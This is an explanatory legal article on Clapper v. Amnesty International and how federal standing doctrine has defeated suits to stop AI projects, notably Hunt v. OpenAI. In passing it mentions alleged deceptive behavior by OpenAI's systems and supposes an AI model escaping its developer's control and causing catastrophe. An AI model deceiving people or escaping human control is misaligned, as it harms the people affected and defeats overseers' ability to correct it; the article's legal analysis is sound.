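# Clapper v. Amnesty International and standing to sue over speculative AI harms

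## What did Clapper decide, and who may sue in a US federal court?

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a group of lawyers, journalists and human rights organizations could not challenge a surveillance law in federal court. They feared that the government would use the law to intercept their calls and emails. The majority held that a feared injury counts only if it is "certainly impending", and that theirs was not. The same rule applies to a lawsuit that asks a judge to stop an AI project before it causes a disaster, because that harm has not happened yet either.

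### Standing to sue

Article III of the US Constitution gives the federal courts power over "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court reads those words to mean that a federal judge may not rule on a legal question merely because someone would like an answer. The person who sues must have a personal stake in the dispute, a requirement lawyers call standing. Justice Antonin Scalia summarized it as a question for the plaintiff, "What's it to you?", and Justice Brett Kavanaugh opened a 2024 opinion with that question, as SCOTUSblog reported.

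The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) is a recent statement of what a plaintiff must show. The plaintiff must show an injury in fact, which is a harm that is concrete, particularized (it affects the plaintiff in a personal and individual way) and either actual or imminent. The injury must be traceable to the conduct the plaintiff is complaining about. It must also be redressable, meaning that the court order the plaintiff wants would probably prevent or repair it.

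Suppose a company discharges pollutants into a river, and people who live nearby have stopped swimming in it. They have lost something they enjoyed, the discharges caused the loss, and an order to stop would help. The Supreme Court found standing on similar facts in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000). Disapproving of pollution, however strongly, does not by itself give someone in another state standing.

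Courts decide whether a plaintiff has standing before they consider the merits, meaning whether the defendant broke the law. If the plaintiff lacks standing, the court has no power to hear the case and dismisses it without deciding who was right. The Supreme Court therefore did not decide in *Clapper* whether the surveillance law was constitutional.

*Foreign Surveillance and the Future of Standing to Sue Post-Clapper* (Congressional Research Service, 2013) traces the standing requirement to the separation of powers, which leaves injuries that all citizens share equally to the elected branches. It also explains that past harm can support a claim for money, but a plaintiff who wants an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it) must show a danger of future injury.

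### The surveillance law and the people who sued

Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the government had to show the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court probable cause to believe that each target was a foreign power or its agent. In 2008 Congress added section 702, which lets the attorney general and the director of national intelligence authorize, for up to a year at a time, surveillance of foreigners whom they reasonably believe to be abroad. The government need not name each target to the court or show that the target is a foreign power or its agent; the court reviews general procedures instead. The government may not target Americans under section 702, but it can collect what they say to foreign targets.

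The plaintiffs sued on the day the amendment became law. The Second Circuit's *Amnesty Int'l U.S. v. Clapper* (2011) lists Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, *The Nation* magazine and several lawyers among them. One of the lawyers, Scott McKay, had clients in terrorism cases, including a detainee at Guantánamo Bay, and communicated by phone and email with witnesses, experts and relatives abroad.

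The plaintiffs had two theories of injury. The first was that the government would probably intercept some of their conversations in the future. The second was that this risk was already harming them, because it led them to avoid certain calls, speak in generalities or travel to meet people in person. They asked for a declaration that section 702 was unconstitutional and a permanent injunction against its use.

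A trial judge found no standing in 2009. Two years later the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reversed. It held that the plaintiffs' work, unlike that of most Americans, created an "objectively reasonable likelihood" of interception. The full appeals court then split evenly on whether to rehear the case, and the government took it to the Supreme Court.

### The five links

Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, rejected the Second Circuit's test because it was weaker than "certainly impending". He added that the Court is "especially rigorous" about standing when a ruling would require it to decide whether another branch of government had violated the Constitution, and that it has often found standing lacking in cases about intelligence and foreign affairs. He then listed five events that would all have to happen for the feared interception to occur.

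1. The government would have to decide to target the plaintiffs' foreign contacts. The plaintiffs had no actual knowledge of whom it was targeting. The journalist Christopher Hedges had sworn that he had "no choice but to assume" the government might be listening, and for Alito an assumption was not evidence. Section 702 also only permits surveillance; it does not order any.

2. The government would have to use section 702 and not some other power. It could still use the older parts of the 1978 act or get information from foreign intelligence services, and it claimed further authority under an executive order. This link did extra damage, because it defeated traceability as well. Even plaintiffs who could prove that an interception was coming would not have shown that it was coming under the law they were attacking.

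3. The surveillance court would have to approve. Alito was unwilling to guess how independent decision-makers would use their judgment, and cited *Whitmore v. Arkansas* (1990), in which the Court had said that a litigant cannot prove in advance how the judicial system will decide his case.

4. The government would have to succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications. Alito gave this one sentence: it was "unclear" whether it would.

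5. The plaintiffs would have to be parties to the particular communications that the government intercepted. This, too, got one sentence.

A chain like this is hard on a plaintiff because all the steps together are less likely than any one of them alone. In a hypothetical chain of five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is about 33% (0.8⁵). At 95% a step, it is still only about 77%. The Court did not put a figure on any link or say what total would have been enough. The real links were also not independent. An agency that badly wants to hear what someone is saying is more likely to target that person, to seek approval and to keep trying until it succeeds, so multiplying five separate estimates would make the outcome look less likely than it was.

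### Spending money to guard against a feared harm

The plaintiffs' second theory was that they had standing because they were already paying for precautions, whatever the odds of interception. The Court held that plaintiffs "cannot manufacture standing" by taking on costs to guard against a harm that is not certainly impending. Otherwise, Alito wrote, quoting a Second Circuit judge, anyone could get an easier test "for the price of a plane ticket". He traced the costs to the plaintiffs' own fear and not to section 702. The government had been monitoring one of McKay's clients under older powers, he added, so McKay had reason to be careful before section 702 existed. The plaintiffs had stressed their need to travel abroad, but the only specific trip they cited was to New York City.

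Spending on precautions can still support standing. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), farmers who grew conventional alfalfa had standing to challenge a decision to deregulate a genetically engineered variety, partly because they would have to test their crops for contamination. In *Clapper*, Alito distinguished that case on its evidence. Growers were already planting the engineered seed in all the major seed-producing areas, and the bees that pollinate alfalfa range over at least two to ten miles, which put the farmers' fields within reach. Spending on a precaution therefore seems to support standing only as far as the plaintiff can prove the danger behind it. In a related ruling, *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Court unanimously held that an organization cannot "spend its way into standing" by paying for research and advocacy against something it opposes.

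### The "substantial risk" footnote

In the opinion's fifth footnote, Alito qualified the main test. He conceded that the Court's cases "do not uniformly require" plaintiffs to prove that a harm is literally certain to occur. In some cases, the Court had found standing based on a "substantial risk" of harm, which might reasonably lead a plaintiff to spend money to avoid it. He did not say whether this test actually differed from the main one. To the extent that it did, he wrote, the *Clapper* plaintiffs failed it too, because their chain of inferences was too long.

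Later cases have used the substantial-risk test, so the conditions in the footnote matter. A plaintiff must plead and prove concrete facts showing that the defendant's own conduct created the risk, and cannot rely on speculation about the free choices of other people who are not before the court.

### Breyer's dissent

Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) with three colleagues, thought the plaintiffs had standing. Nobody denied that intercepting a private call is a concrete and particularized injury, and an order against section 702 would prevent it. The only remaining question was whether the interception was "actual or imminent", and he thought it was as likely as most future events that common sense tells us to expect.

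Breyer based his conclusion on ordinary facts. The plaintiffs talked to the friends, relatives and lawyers of terrorism suspects about subjects that fell within the statute's definition of foreign intelligence. The government had a strong motive to listen and the technical capacity to do so. It had already intercepted some 10,000 calls and 20,000 emails involving one of McKay's clients. Of the government's 1,676 applications to the surveillance court in 2011, the government withdrew two and the court approved the rest, 30 of them with changes. Breyer acknowledged that one can always imagine an exception, such as a special chemical that keeps the streets dry in pouring rain, but he thought that whoever claims an exception should have to show it.

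Alito, writing for the majority, traced the steps leading to a single interception, while Breyer asked whether the government would intercept at least one communication of at least one plaintiff. The second probability can be much higher. If each conversation had a 1% chance of interception (again an invented figure), the chance of at least one interception among 300 independent conversations would be about 95%.

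On the law, Justice Breyer wrote in dissent that certainty "is not, and never has been, the touchstone of standing". The Court had said in 1923 that a certainly impending injury "is enough", which makes it sufficient without making it necessary. Elsewhere, he argued, the phrase "certainly impending" concerned when a harm would happen, not whether it would. He found no earlier case that had used those words to deny standing, though he admitted he had not read every one. The Court had also repeatedly accepted less than certainty. It had let landlords challenge a rent ordinance before they had tried to raise a rent that would trigger it, and nursing home residents challenge transfers that nobody was yet carrying out. He asked whether a court would really turn away homeowners because an unlawful dam gave them a 60% rather than a 90% chance of a flood.

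Breyer's argument about precedent seems stronger than the majority's, given what the majority conceded in a footnote. The justices disagreed more about proof. Alito wanted specific facts about what the government was doing, while Breyer would have inferred them from the government's motives and record. Breyer's proposed test still required a "reasonable probability" or "high probability" of harm. He cited lower court rulings that had accepted much smaller risks, including a raised lifetime risk of skin cancer, but he did not need them to find for these plaintiffs.

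### What the Snowden disclosures showed

In June 2013, less than four months after the decision, newspapers began to report on classified documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, later described the program in its *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014). In one part of the program, PRISM, the government sent an identifier such as an email address to an internet company, which had to hand over messages to and from that identifier. In the other, "upstream" collection, telecommunications providers had to help the NSA collect communications in transit. The board found no evidence of intentional abuse.

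Upstream collection included messages that were only *about* a target, such as an email between two other people with the target's address in its text. That undercut the majority's chain, which assumed that the government could reach the plaintiffs only through contacts it had targeted. Three senators on the intelligence committee wrote to the solicitor general, the government's lawyer before the Supreme Court, to complain that "about" collection clearly made interception of the plaintiffs' communications more likely and that the government's arguments had been misleading. Senator Ron Wyden's office published the letter in *Udall, Wyden, Heinrich Urge Solicitor General to Set Record Straight* (2013). The senators did not claim to know whether the decision would have been different.

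The Justice Department replied that the plaintiffs' claim would have been "equally speculative". Jameel Jaffer, who had argued the case for the plaintiffs, disagreed on the legal site Just Security. He wrote that with that knowledge, the plaintiffs would have argued that the scanning of their messages was itself the injury.

Alito also wrote for the majority that the ruling would not shield section 702 from review, because the government had to notify anyone against whom it meant to use evidence from that surveillance in court, and that person could challenge the surveillance. The solicitor general had given the Court the same assurance. But The Intercept's *DOJ Still Ducking Scrutiny* (2014) reports that no criminal defendant had by then received such a notice. The Justice Department began giving notice only after this became public.

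The plaintiffs could not have proved any of this when they sued. Courts assess standing as of the day of filing, and the plaintiffs had filed on the day the law took effect. The program's workings and the government's reading of the statute were secret. At oral argument, someone suggested that the government could tell a judge in private whether it was intercepting the plaintiffs' communications. Alito called the idea "puzzling" because the burden of proof was on the plaintiffs and a terrorist could use such a procedure to find out whether he was under surveillance.

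The leaks did not remove the standing problem for other plaintiffs either. That July, the Congressional Research Service thought the plaintiffs in a new round of lawsuits were better placed than those in *Clapper*, because customers of the phone company Verizon could point to a court order covering their own records. But it still expected them to struggle to show that the government would use those records in a way that harmed them.

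## How has Clapper been used against suits to stop AI?

In September 2025, a federal judge in Hawaii relied on *Clapper* to dismiss *Hunt v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit that sought to keep OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, out of the state until it adopted better safety measures. The dismissal appears to be the most direct use of *Clapper* so far against an attempt to stop an AI product. Federal judges had already rejected lawsuits from people who feared a technological disaster before *Clapper* was decided, and one of those cases began in the same court.

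### The suit to stop the Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii to halt the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator on the French-Swiss border, because they feared it would destroy the Earth. The court's order in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) lists three ways they thought this might happen. The collisions could turn the planet into a "strangelet" (a lump of exotic matter), create a tiny black hole into which the Earth would fall, or produce a magnetic monopole (a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole) that set off a runaway reaction. Sancho and Wagner acknowledged that scientists had competing theories. The US government submitted a safety review from CERN, the European organization that runs the accelerator. The review found "no basis for any concerns" about new particles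 or forms of matter.

The only American law that might have applied to the European machine was the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of "major Federal actions". Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case because the United States' involvement did not amount to a major federal action. It had paid less than 10% of the construction cost ($531 million out of $5.84 billion) and had only a non-voting observer on CERN's council. She also rejected an argument from Europe's precautionary principle, which holds that one should act against a serious danger without waiting for proof, because it had never become part of US law. The government had also argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing, but she did not rule on that question.

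Wagner appealed. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Hawaii and California, upheld the dismissal because Wagner lacked standing. They wrote that he had at most alleged that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences", and that a speculative fear of future harm was not an injury in fact. They ruled two and a half years before *Clapper*, and Wagner lost under a test, "some credible threat of harm", that sounds easier to meet than "certainly impending".

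The judges added that he would have lost even if he had shown an injury. CERN owned and ran the collider, and he had never properly served it with the lawsuit, so an order against the US government would have changed nothing. They wrote that "the alleged injury, destruction of the earth, is in no way attributable to" the government's failure to write an environmental impact statement.

The decision is only three pages long and generally does not count as precedent. The judges did not discuss how likely the disaster was or whether its size should matter, so a later court could treat a better-supported fear of catastrophe differently. A plaintiff suing over AI would also find the right defendant more easily, since OpenAI is an American company that controls its own systems.

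### The "town hall meeting" remark

Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed *Cousart v. OpenAI* in May 2024. *Judge Faults Lengthy ChatGPT Complaint As Akin To Town Hall Fodder* (2024), from the legal news service Mealey's, described the case as a class complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft over the training of AI, brought partly under California's Unfair Competition Law.

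According to a news report on ciplawyer.cn (2024), Chhabria complained of "irrelevant" asides, including more than three pages about copyright in a suit that made no copyright claim. He also objected to "rhetoric and policy grievances" that a federal court could not resolve. He wrote that AI might well raise grave concerns for society, but that the plaintiffs had to understand they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

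The Hawaii judge later quoted this remark in *Hunt* and described *Cousart* as a complaint about AI's risks to humanity. But the remark is weak support for a ruling on standing, because Chhabria was objecting to what the plaintiffs had put in their complaint, and neither report mentions standing or *Clapper*. Plaintiffs can fix that kind of fault by writing a shorter complaint, which would not cure a lack of standing.

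### Hunt v. OpenAI

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate who lives in Hawaii, wrote in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that he had spent two years working with state legislators on bills to create an Office of AI Safety and apply the precautionary principle to AI. The bills died early. In May 2025 he sued OpenAI in federal court, representing himself.

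Hunt had stronger support than Wagner in one respect. CERN's own reviewers had rejected Wagner's fears, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed a 2023 statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority.

He asked for an injunction barring OpenAI from offering its products and services in Hawaii until it could demonstrate "comprehensive safety measures". In his article he called this a pause, not a permanent ban. Among other things, OpenAI would have to restore an earlier commitment to devote 20% of its resources to alignment and safety research, reform its governance, and add safeguards against the manipulation of democratic processes.

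Hunt made five claims, all under state law:

- **Public nuisance:** OpenAI was unreasonably interfering with rights that the public shares.
- **Public trust:** OpenAI was violating a doctrine, based on Hawaii's constitution, that requires the state to protect natural resources.
- **Design defect:** OpenAI's products were less safe than ordinary consumers would expect.
- **Failure to warn:** OpenAI had not adequately warned people about known risks, such as deceptive behavior by its systems.
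- **Negligent design:** OpenAI had put commercial interests ahead of its duty of care.

A federal court can hear state-law claims like these when the parties are citizens of different states, but the plaintiff must still satisfy Article III. This mattered in Hunt's case because he thought Hawaii's courts would have been more generous about standing.

### "Could" and "may"

On September 17, 2025, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the complaint in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.* The judge cited *Clapper*'s "certainly impending" test and quoted eight passages from the complaint, emphasizing the hedging words. Hunt alleged, for example, that professional jobs in Hawaii "could" face disruption, that AI systems "may" misappropriate Hawaiian cultural knowledge and "might" affect infrastructure related to defense, and that they "have the potential" to worsen inequality.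 The judge found all of these allegations conclusory and, quoting *Clapper*, dependent on "a highly attenuated chain of possibilities". The judge also found the economic and social harms too general to be concrete.

In *Clapper*, Alito examined each step in the chain of events leading to the alleged harm. The Hawaii judge did not list the steps between OpenAI's conduct and a harm such as job loss, or identify which steps were doubtful. The judge also did not mention *Clapper*'s "substantial risk" footnote. Hunt would probably have failed that test too, for lack of concrete facts, but an AI plaintiff with a stronger complaint could reasonably ask a court to apply it.

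Hunt also lost at an earlier stage than the *Clapper* plaintiffs, who lost at summary judgment, when a plaintiff needs evidence. He lost on a motion to dismiss, when a judge takes the facts in the complaint as true. The judge therefore found only that Hunt's allegations, even if true, did not describe an imminent injury to him, not that he was wrong about AI. Even if Hunt had written that AI *will* eliminate professional jobs in Hawaii, the judge could have disregarded the statement as a bare conclusion unless he had added facts to support it.

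Hedging is a harder problem for someone who sues over a catastrophe. An expert who thinks there is a 10% chance of disaster can honestly write only that it "could" happen, so a plaintiff who writes "will" to satisfy the court is claiming more than the expert believes.

However, the eight passages were about jobs, tourism, culture, language, defense, misinformation and inequality, not human extinction or a loss of control over AI. The complaint cited warnings from AI experts and industry leaders, which the judge summarized in the background section but did not return to when analyzing the injury. *Hunt* is therefore good authority against suits over diffuse social harm, but weaker on whether a risk of being killed can support standing.

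### Expertise and a personal stake

Hunt also had to show that the harm was particularized. The judge found that he had described broad risks to Hawaii's economy, culture and society without explaining how they would affect him differently from other residents.

He had argued that his specialized knowledge of AI safety and years of advocacy set him apart. He cited Hawaii Supreme Court decisions that, on his reading, give standing to people with technical expertise and long involvement in a public issue. The judge replied that a federal court applies the stricter federal rules, and cited two precedents against him. In *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1988), the Ninth Circuit had held that a plaintiff's "computer expertise" was irrelevant without a personal stake. In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), the Supreme Court had held that an organization's expertise and long concern with a subject did not entitle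 it to sue on the public's behalf.

AI safety researchers' knowledge could help prove at trial that a system is dangerous, but it does not give them standing to sue. An accountant in Honolulu who had lost clients to ChatGPT would have a stronger claim to standing than Hunt, even if she knew nothing about how the system worked, because she would already have been harmed.

Comparing the plaintiff with other people works reasonably well for harms like job losses, which fall on some people and not others. It works less well for extinction, because if a plaintiff had to be affected differently, nobody could sue over a danger that everyone shared equally.

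### One company among several

OpenAI's other main argument was about redressability. It pointed out that other companies also had AI systems on the market and that Hunt had not alleged that these competitors had adequate safeguards. If a judge ordered OpenAI out of Hawaii, the competitors could stay. Hunt answered that OpenAI had an "overwhelming market position" and that, under *Massachusetts v. EPA*, a 2007 climate case, stopping a major contributor to a problem is enough.

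The judge agreed with OpenAI. According to the order, *Massachusetts* was different because Congress had authorized that kind of challenge and had given the state a procedural right, which Hunt lacked. Such a right relaxes the usual requirements for redressability and immediacy.

Whether this reasoning is fair depends on the harm. An order against OpenAI alone would help people endangered by a defect that only ChatGPT has, but it would do much less to stop AI in general from disrupting the job market. Hunt's request also covered only Hawaii, which the judge did not mention but which matters for a catastrophe. OpenAI could have gone on training more powerful models elsewhere, and blocking subscriptions in Hawaii would not have protected people there from a model that escaped human control.

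A plaintiff can reduce the problem by suing more companies. The California suit of November 2026 names five AI developers. But a defendant could still make OpenAI's argument by pointing to developers in other countries.

### What happened after the dismissal

The judge thought Hunt could "conceivably" describe an imminent and personal injury that an injunction would remedy, and gave him until October 8 to amend four of his five claims. Hunt could not amend the fifth, his public trust claim, because the doctrine binds the state and its agencies, not private companies. He had relied heavily on that claim, arguing in a July filing that Hawaii's courts had "already established the exact legal framework" for OpenAI's conduct, according to the summary in MLex's *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied* (2025).

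Hunt filed an amended complaint and asked again for an injunction. On October 9 the judge ordered OpenAI to respond, according to Law360's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). A week later, *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (Mealey's, 2025) reported that the company had given much the same answer as before, that possible future harms to Hawaii were not an injury and that an order against OpenAI alone would not prevent them. Press coverage appears to stop there, with no final ruling reported.

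### What an AI tool could do and what it did

In July 2026, a federal judge in the Northern District of California made a similar distinction in a privacy case, *Thele v. Google*. Google had required users to opt in to Gemini, its AI model, as a "Smart" feature, but later turned it on by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet. The plaintiffs claimed that Gemini was tracking their private communications and "could have" picked up financial, medical and other sensitive information.

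Vivian Wen, a lawyer, reports on the blog Inside Class Actions that the plaintiffs lost because they did not identify any personal data that Gemini had "actually accessed or used". The judge held that they also lacked standing to ask for an injunction, because they could switch the feature off and so faced no "real or immediate threat" of future harm.

Wen thinks the principle could apply broadly, requiring plaintiffs to plausibly allege what an AI tool did and not just what it could do. Her firm defends technology companies against class actions, so she has some interest in a broad reading. Her summary does not mention *Clapper*, but the plaintiffs faced a similar difficulty. The people who sued over surveillance did not know whom the government was targeting, and Gmail users are unlikely to know exactly which of their messages an AI model has processed. In both cases, the defendant was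 much better placed to know.

The reasoning about injunctions in *Thele* would not apply to a catastrophe, because a Gmail user can turn Gemini off for herself but cannot opt out of a pandemic caused by a pathogen that someone else designed with an AI model.

If courts follow Wen's principle, though, suits over catastrophic risk will be very hard to bring, because the plaintiff wants an injunction before the system does anything. The best evidence might then be smaller harms that a system had already caused. Past harm alone would not be enough for an injunction, but it could make a prediction of further harm more credible.

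### The cases that reach a federal judge

Yu and Hutson (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, looked at what federal courts decide when AI is part of a dispute. They searched a government database for opinions that used the term "artificial intelligence" in the first ten pages, found 727, and removed 168 in which AI was not central, leaving 559 from 2006 to April 2026. They developed categories by hand, had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort most of the opinions, and checked a sample of the results.

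| Subject of the dispute | Opinions |
|---|---|
| AI used in the legal process itself | 217 |
| Intellectual property | 135 |
| Consumer protection | 86 |
| Data protection | 43 |
| Harmful conduct | 38 |
| Discrimination and civil rights | 22 |
| Competition | 18 |

The largest group of opinions is mostly about people who submitted AI-generated court filings. Of the other 342, 38 (11%) are mainly about harmful conduct such as negligence, and some of those are about money. In one of the more serious cases, a passenger sued over a past harm, a sexual assault that she said happened during an Uber ride. Uber's machine learning model had flagged the ride as high-risk, and the company allegedly neither changed the driver nor warned her.

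Yu and Hutson started from the legal scholar Ryan Calo's list of AI policy problems and found no litigation in his category of safety and certification. They also compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures and harms. About 26% of its incidents (261) came under AI safety, failures and limitations, a category with no clear counterpart in the opinions. Part of that gap comes from labeling, because the database sorts incidents by what went wrong, while courts sort cases by legal claim. A case about an injury from a badly designed system could appear in the opinions as negligence.

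The study describes standing as one of several barriers that can end a case before a judge considers the harm, along with personal jurisdiction and contracts that send disputes to private arbitration. It does not count how many cases failed on standing, so it cannot show how often *Clapper* or related rules decided the outcome. It also cannot account for suits that were never filed because a lawyer advised that they were hopeless.

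### Suing before the disaster

In September 2026, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* addressed whether anyone can sue to stop AI before disaster strikes, now that AI executives increasingly say their own technology could threaten humanity. Lawyers answered "Not So Fast", according to the headline.

Yu and Hutson are also pessimistic. They think courts are poorly placed to intervene against emerging AI risks, and that near misses that harm no identifiable person are unlikely to lead to litigation. They cite the legal scholars Yehuda Adar and Ronen Perry, who note that a negligence claim typically requires actual harm.

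A plaintiff who wants to stop an AI project needs a legal claim that covers risk, as well as standing to bring it. If a judge accepted that a 5% risk of death from an AI system was an injury in fact, the plaintiff could bring her case, but she might still lose a negligence claim because the system had not yet hurt her.

OpenAI made a similar argument against Hunt's nuisance claim. In a June 2025 filing quoted in MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025), the company argued that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from the use of a lawful product, and that AI safety was a political question for Congress and the president. The Hawaii judge did not decide either point in September 2025 because Hunt had not shown standing.

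## Can a small chance of catastrophe count as an injury?

A federal court could accept a risk of catastrophe as an injury without departing from *Clapper*. The Supreme Court has said that a substantial risk of future harm can support an injunction, and in 2006 a federal appeals court let an environmental group sue over a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 200,000. But the Supreme Court has never said how large a "substantial" risk is, and the same appeals court adopted a stricter test a year later.

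### Risk as a ground for an injunction

In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Supreme Court let an anti-abortion group challenge an Ohio law that made it a crime to tell certain lies in a political campaign. Nobody was prosecuting the group, but it had standing because, as the Harvard law professor Richard Fallon notes, it faced a "credible threat" of enforcement. The Court also said that a future injury can count if it is certainly impending or if there is a "substantial risk" that it will occur, an alternative that Alito had put in a footnote in *Clapper*.

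The wording of *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* helps an AI plaintiff more than its facts do. The group had already faced a complaint under the Ohio law and planned to criticize candidates again, so the Court could use past events to judge the risk of another complaint. A court can't judge the risk of a disaster that way if it has never happened.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) is more useful. A credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Court held that 1,853 of them had standing because the bureau had sent misleading reports about them to businesses. The other 6,332 had the same alert in their files, but the bureau had not sent it to anyone. They argued that the risk of disclosure was itself an injury. The Court replied that the mere risk of future harm is not enough for standing in a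 suit for damages. *Standing and Probabilistic Injury* (Bradley and Young, 2024) quotes the Court's example of a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver, arrives safely, and so has no grounds for a lawsuit.

A person may, however, seek an injunction to prevent a future harm "so long as the risk of harm is sufficiently imminent and substantial". The ruling on damages therefore does not stop someone who wants a judge to halt an AI project, because she is asking for an injunction.

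The plaintiff still has to show that the risk is "sufficiently" large and near, a requirement for which the Court cited *Clapper*'s footnote. The footnote also bars speculation about other people's free choices, which could matter a good deal for AI. If a terrorist used a chatbot to design a pathogen, the harm would depend on the terrorist's choice, but if a system escaped its developer's control and caused the harm itself, the harm might not depend on any third person's choice.

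The Court also left open whether distress caused by a risk could count as a separate injury. A plaintiff distressed by the risks of AI might try this argument, but Bradley and Young doubt it works for worries that almost anyone could have. They imagine a "Law Professors' Peace of Mind Act" that lets academics sue over any illegal government action that upsets them, and expect the Court would strike it down.

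### Weighing the odds by the harm

Some judges have held that a smaller risk can count as an injury if the threatened harm is worse. The leading case is *Mountain States Legal Foundation v. Glickman* (1996), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to federal agencies.

Beetles were killing pine trees in a national forest in Montana, and the dead wood was a fire hazard. The Forest Service chose a logging plan that would leave 94.6% of the high-risk fuel in place. The plaintiffs, who included a lumber company and local groups, preferred a plan that would leave 85.8%. A trial judge called the extra wildfire risk "mere speculation". The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that the more drastic the injury, the smaller the increase in probability a plaintiff needs to show. It relied partly on a case about a radio tower that might worsen flooding,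 in which another appeals court had said that "even a small probability of injury" can be enough if a court order would reduce it.

The plaintiffs had two advantages that a plaintiff suing over AI harms may lack. The Forest Service had itself compared the fire risk of each plan, so the judges did not have to estimate it. And one member of the plaintiff groups hiked and camped in exactly the area the plan covered. The plaintiffs had standing but lost most of the case on the merits.

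The D.C. Circuit went further in *Nat Resrc Def Cncl v. EPA* (2006), a dispute over methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) argued that the Environmental Protection Agency had allowed too much of it. NRDC's expert predicted more than ten deaths and more than 2,000 cases of nonfatal skin cancer. Judge Randolph spread the ten deaths over 293 million Americans and the 145 years in the expert's model, which gave a risk of 1 in 4.2 billion per person per year, and held that NRDC lacked standing. He also quoted an opposing expert, who had calculated that the first death among NRDC's members would take about 12,000 years, even if they were otherwise immortal.

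According to Leiter's *Substance or Illusion?* (2009), the court withdrew its March 2006 opinion that August and conceded that some of its unstated assumptions had been wrong. Leiter, a law professor, had worked on NRDC's briefs. The judges now accepted that the rule created a lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer of about 1 in 200,000. At that rate, two to four of NRDC's nearly half a million members would get the disease, which was enough for standing. NRDC then lost on the merits (Environmental Law Reporter, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*, 2006).

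Much of the change seems to come from the unit of time. In a footnote to the first opinion, Randolph put each American's chance of nonfatal skin cancer at 1 in 21 million over 145 years. But his inputs (2,000 cases, 293 million people, 145 years) give a chance of 1 in 21 million *per year*. Over a century, the chance is about 1 in 210,000, close to the figure the court later accepted.

### The stricter test

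A year later, in *Public Citizen v. NHTSA*, the D.C. Circuit (2007) considered a federal standard for systems that warn drivers about underinflated tires. Public Citizen, a consumer group with 130,000 members, thought the standard was too weak and that a better one would prevent some of its members from having accidents.

Then-Judge Kavanaugh, who wrote the opinion, said that combining 130,000 members' claims did not help the group, because each one was "still remote and speculative". He required that the agency's action substantially increase the risk and that the total risk, including the increase, also be substantial. The court asked Public Citizen for more evidence, and in January 2008 held that the group had failed the test, as summarized in ELR's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Safety Admin* (2008). Judge David Sentelle wanted courts to stop recognizing probabilistic harm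 as an injury altogether, because he thought the doctrine was making them look like legislatures.

Neither requirement refers to the severity of the harm, so a plaintiff who faces a tiny risk of death would find *Public Citizen* much harder to satisfy than *Mountain States*. Kavanaugh later joined the Supreme Court and wrote the majority opinion in *TransUnion*.

Leiter argues that courts should not require a minimum level of risk for standing. She thinks that small risks are real injuries, that a threshold forces citizens to pay for expensive statistical evidence before a case has properly begun, and that legislators are better placed than judges to decide which risks matter. She also points out that other appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, had been more lenient, though those rulings came before *Clapper*. The Ninth Circuit covers California, so it would hear appeals in many federal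 suits against AI developers.

### One chance in a million

The expected value of a harm is its probability multiplied by its size. In *Standing's Expected Value*, Nash (2013) makes the most ambitious version of the argument from severity, that anyone who has suffered a loss with a positive expected value has suffered an injury in fact. In *Standing Uncertainty*, Sand (2015) makes the related proposal that courts should use expected value to decide whether a risk is "substantial" under *Clapper*.

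Suppose an AI project creates a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, but each plaintiff's own chance of dying is only one in a million. The table compares this with a pollutant that gives each person an independent one-in-a-million chance of death. It also includes an organization of 490,000 members, about the size of NRDC.

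| What the court measures | AI project that might kill everyone | Pollutant that might kill each person separately |
|---|---|---|
| One plaintiff's chance of death | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths worldwide | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Expected deaths among the members | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Chance that at least one member dies | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 39% |

For a risk this small, whether anyone can sue depends on how the judge measures it. Measured by expected deaths worldwide, it is a larger disaster than most that reach a court, but a judge who follows Kavanaugh and looks at one plaintiff would probably dismiss the case.

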